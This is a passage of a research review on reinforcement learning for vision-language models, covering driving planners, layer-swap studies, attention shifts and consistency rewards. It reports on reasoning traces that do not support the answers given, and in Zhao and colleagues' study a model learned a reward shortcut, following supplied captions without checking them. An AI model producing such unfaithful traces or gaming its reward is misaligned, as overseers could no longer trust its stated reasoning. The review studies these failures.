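A model that always follows its trace is therefore easier to mislead when the trace is bad, but it is also easier to check than one that ignores its trace. It would be better for the model to correct the false statement in the trace. Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw this in commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, whose traces were also more consistent overall. The companies' training methods are not public, so this does not show which part of training made the difference.

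### Paths and explanations in driving

In driving, the answer is a planned path, a series of positions the car should pass through. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of the driving model Alpamayo, one after SFT and one after further reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the checkpoints' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then measured which checkpoint's path was closer to the one an expert driver took.

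The reinforcement learning checkpoint improved the car's sideways position most reliably when its explanation was better than the SFT checkpoint's. But it often improved the path when neither explanation fitted the scene, and even when the SFT explanation was better. When the two explanations were similar, the car's position along the road improved by about the same amount whether or not they fitted the scene.

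Splitting 200 scenes into several categories leaves few in each, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and path inconclusive. Alpamayo's training also seems to have rewarded both the reasoning and the path, so it does not test outcome reward alone.

Their own training runs are a cleaner test, and they point the other way. Foutter and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on driving data with explanations, then ran GRPO with a reward based only on path error. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked five links in each response. On about 20,000 scenarios from Germany, the results were:

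| Link | After SFT | After GRPO on path error |
|---|---|---|
| Scene to description | 48.0% | 51.7% |
| Description to justification | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| Justification to stated maneuver | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Stated maneuver to path | 60.1% | 73.6% |
| Justification to path | 43.2% | 59.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% |

The average path error fell by about a third, and consistency improved most in the two links that involve the path. This suggests that GRPO makes the path match the words more often by improving how the planner draws it, even if the words hardly change. After SFT alone, for example, the planner may state that it will turn right and then draw a poor right turn.

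A path is also much harder to guess than an option letter. Outcome reward therefore does not always reduce consistency. The declines come from short-answer tasks, mostly multiple choice, where a model can easily find the right answer without its reasoning trace.

### What improves inside the network

If the traces often don't support the answers, something else must account for much of the gain in accuracy. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, looked for it in three families of released models, each trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. They used three tests:

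- **Vision:** the model answers correctly with the image and wrongly with a black image.
- **Vision to reasoning:** the model answers correctly with the image, and again when a written description replaces it.
- **Reasoning:** the model solves mathematics problems that have no image.

They then built hybrid models in what they call a Frankenstein-style analysis. They divided the layers of each network into early, middle and late thirds and copied some thirds from the reinforcement learning model into the SFT model. The table includes the hybrid with the middle and late thirds copied over:

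| Model family | Test | SFT | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Vision | 47 | 42 | 42 |
| | Vision to reasoning | 55 | 61 | 59 |
| | Reasoning | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| MMR1 | Vision | 44 | 50 | 37 |
| | Vision to reasoning | 46 | 54 | 51 |
| | Reasoning | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Revisual | Vision | 40 | 35 | 42 |
| | Vision to reasoning | 56 | 59 | 59 |
| | Reasoning | 81 | 88 | 85 |

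Reinforcement learning raised the vision-to-reasoning score in all three families, while the vision score fell in two. The vision score can fall because the model perceives less, or because it learns to guess the answer from the question alone and therefore also succeeds with the black image.

Li and colleagues conclude that the useful changes are in the middle and late layers, but the hybrids only partly support this. Copying the early and middle thirds raised the vision-to-reasoning score by 8, 4 and 2 points, about as much as copying the middle and late thirds, and copying the middle third alone also raised it in every family. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests that each test had only about 100 questions, so differences of 3 to 5 points could easily be noise.

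They also repeated OpenMMReasoner's reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen. Full training raised the vision-to-reasoning score from 21 to 29 and the reasoning score from 26 to 34. With the late layers frozen, the scores were 27 and 34, so most of the gain remained, contrary to their report that freezing these layers eliminates it. With the early layers frozen, the scores were 31 and 36. The results suggest that reinforcement learning does not need to change the early layers, but they don't show that it needs to change the late ones.

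In all three model families, the tokens of the reasoning trace attended more to the image in the middle and late layers after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

### Using what the model already perceives

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in agents that act over several turns instead of answering one question. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four environments, with rewards mainly for completing the task. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes; in Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target; in EzPoints, it combines numbers on cards to make 12; and in the fourth, it searches rooms for an object. After 150 training steps, the success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban.

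Zhang and colleagues tested perception separately from planning by asking simple questions about still images, such as how many holes the FrozenLake grid contains. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 points during reinforcement learning, although the training did not include such questions. SFT on 2,400 expert runs per environment did not improve accuracy on them.

A vision-language model first processes the image in a vision encoder and then passes the result to its language layers. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to read the answers from each part:

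| Environment | Place in the network | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Vision encoder | 66–69% throughout | |
| | Middle language layer | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Sokoban | Vision encoder | 21–24% throughout | |
| | Middle language layer | 47.9% | 63.6% |

The language layers got measurably better at these tasks, but the encoder did not. The starting model also had more information than it used. A probe could read the number of holes from its middle layer in 80.6% of images, but the model counted them correctly in only 28.9%. The probe had the advantage of training on such questions, but the gap is still large.

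Attention shifted towards the image, though only slightly. Relative to the average token, the attention to each image token rose from 0.340 to 0.358, and the attention to each text token fell from 2.70 to 2.66. To test whether such a shift can improve answers, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed bias to the attention in the later half of the untrained model's language layers:

| Environment | No change | More attention to the image | More attention to the text |
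|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.9% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| EzPoints | 82.2% | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| Sokoban | 25.0% | 27.9% | 24.3% |
| Object search | 78.8% | 80.5% | 78.8% |

More attention to the image helped in all four environments, which supports the proposed mechanism, but the effects are small. The EzPoints percentages are consistent with a test set of 180 images, in which case the gain there would be two images. The researchers also chose the strength of the bias by trying several values, so it may not match the shift that training produced.

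The title's claim about perception is also somewhat too general. The evidence comes mainly from one small model, with a single check on a second, and stable probe accuracy does not rule out other changes in the encoder. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different method improved visual representations compared with SFT. That method, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

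### When there is no trace to train

Wang's medical experiment uses no reasoning trace, so reinforcement learning can improve only how the model goes directly from question and image to answer. Unlike the radiology-report study, which used text alone, it tests whether the answers depend on the images. Wang ran SFT on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 10,000 questions, then GRPO with a reward for the correct option and a small reward for format. Each test question came with its own image, no image, or an image from another question.

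A question shows a visual benefit if the model answers correctly with the right image and wrongly with the swapped one. The results on 2,000 questions were:

| Model | Right image | No image | Swapped image | Visual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.7% | 36.5% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| After SFT | 52.8% | 36.2% | 34.6% | 26.7% |
| After SFT and GRPO | 52.6% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 26.6% |

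In this pipeline, the answers' dependence on the image changed during SFT and hardly at all during reinforcement learning with GRPO. SFT created a visual benefit on 155 questions and removed one on 203, while GRPO created one on 23 and removed one on 24. GRPO changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to +0.4).

About 70% of groups contained both better and worse answers, so a lack of training signal does not explain the result. But the checkpoint Wang used, chosen because it did best on validation questions, had trained on only 500 questions with four answers each. Wang also did not measure how much the results vary between seeds. The experiment shows that GRPO can run normally without changing much, but a longer run might have improved the direct path.

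### Rewarding consistency

The proposed remedies make the reward depend partly on the trace. Chen and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the model to compute the probability of the answer given the question, video and trace. Correct responses receive a bonus if this probability is at or above roughly their group's average. Because all the responses in a group share the same video, differences in probability come mainly from the traces, even though the copy could predict the answer without them.

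Huang and colleagues rewarded a trace if the model gave the same correct answer before and after the options were shuffled. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model to detect inconsistencies in driving explanations and added its score to the reward for the path.

Kancheti and colleagues set minimum levels instead. At least 95% of correct responses should have a consistent trace, and 95% of the statements about the image should be true. A further requirement concerns the boxes that the model draws around objects. GRPO computes a separate advantage for each requirement and adds them up:

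A = A(task) + λ₁ × A(consistency) + λ₂ × A(true statements) + λ₃ × A(boxes)

Each weight λ starts at 1 and changes after every batch by 0.05 times the shortfall. If 75% of correct responses are consistent, λ₁ rises by 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.01. Once the share exceeds 95%, λ₁ falls. Only correct answers count towards consistency, because otherwise the model could meet the requirement with wrong answers that follow from wrong reasoning.

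| Remedy | Consistency, GRPO → remedy | Result, GRPO → remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, likelihood bonus | 57.9% → 82.4% | accuracy 52.3% → 57.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, shuffled options (MMVU) | 79.7% → 82.8% | accuracy 60.8% → 65.6% |
| Kancheti and colleagues, minimum levels | 73.9% → 98.3% | accuracy 65.2% → 67.2% |
| Foutter and colleagues, learned critic | 43.4% → 61.4% | path error 4.17 → 4.32 |

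All four remedies made traces more consistent. Three also raised accuracy, while the driving planner did slightly worse on its main task. Yu and colleagues' rewards for causal importance and sufficiency likewise improved traces with little or no loss in performance.

About half of the gain in consistency that Chen and colleagues report comes from dropping the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is one part of their method. Dropping the penalty alone raised consistency from 57.9% to 70.0% and accuracy to 55.4%. They suggest that the penalty mostly constrains the trace, because the trace has far more tokens than the answer, so the answer can improve while the trace stays close to what the starting model would have written. If they are right, part of the inconsistency comes from a common GRPO setting and not from the outcome reward.

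When Kancheti and colleagues simply added consistency and box accuracy to the reward, mismatches fell from 26.1% to 4.2% and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, although they argue that ordinary rewards for consistency do not solve the problem. Multiplying the rewards together left mismatches at 19.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The separate advantages therefore seem to matter mainly for the extra two points of accuracy. Keeping every λ fixed at 1 also gave 1.1% mismatches and 66.3% accuracy, so adjusting the weights during training adds little.

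### Grounding and shortcuts

A consistent trace can still describe an answer the model has already chosen. For example, a model that reads "box" from the image could earn the consistency reward by ending its trace with "so it must be the box". Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. None of these four remedies directly tests whether the answer depends on the trace.

Requiring true statements about the image makes it harder to earn the reward with an invented justification. In Kancheti's experiment, the share of true statements rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. GPT-5.4 judged the statements, while a different model provided the rewards during training, so the improvement is not specific to the model that gave the rewards.

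Foutter and colleagues tested their driving planner on 66 scenes to which an image generator had added a hazard, such as a falling cyclist. The planner trained with the critic reacted appropriately in both its explanation and its path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the planner trained on path error alone. This difference is too small to show that better explanations make driving safer.

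Wang tried to strengthen the link between the model's answers and the image directly, by adding a training objective that raised the correct answer's score with the right image relative to its score with a missing or swapped one. The first version went wrong because the model writes the option letter and the bracket before it as a single token, while the scoring program checked for the letter alone. As a result, the option it scored highest differed from the model's actual answer on 906 of 1,500 questions. After Wang corrected this, the objective improved on the training questions but brought no stable benefit on validation questions compared with ordinary GRPO.

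Zhao and colleagues found that combining a consistency reward with altered prompts produced an unwanted shortcut. To 40% of the spatial and counting questions in their training data, they added a true caption, a false caption, a correct start to the trace or a false start, each equally often. With the ordinary outcome reward, these additions made the model much better at ignoring false captions, but its traces still became less consistent. The researchers then gave credit only when the answer was right and the trace supported it.

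This preserved consistency, but the model learned to follow the true captions and correct openings instead of checking them against the image. Following a true caption is an easy way to get full reward, because the trace and the answer are then both correct. After a false opening, the model has to notice the error, correct it in the trace and answer accordingly. If it almost never does so, GRPO gets hardly any signal from those questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the starting model must be able to tell good information from bad before these rewards can produce both robust answers and consistent traces.
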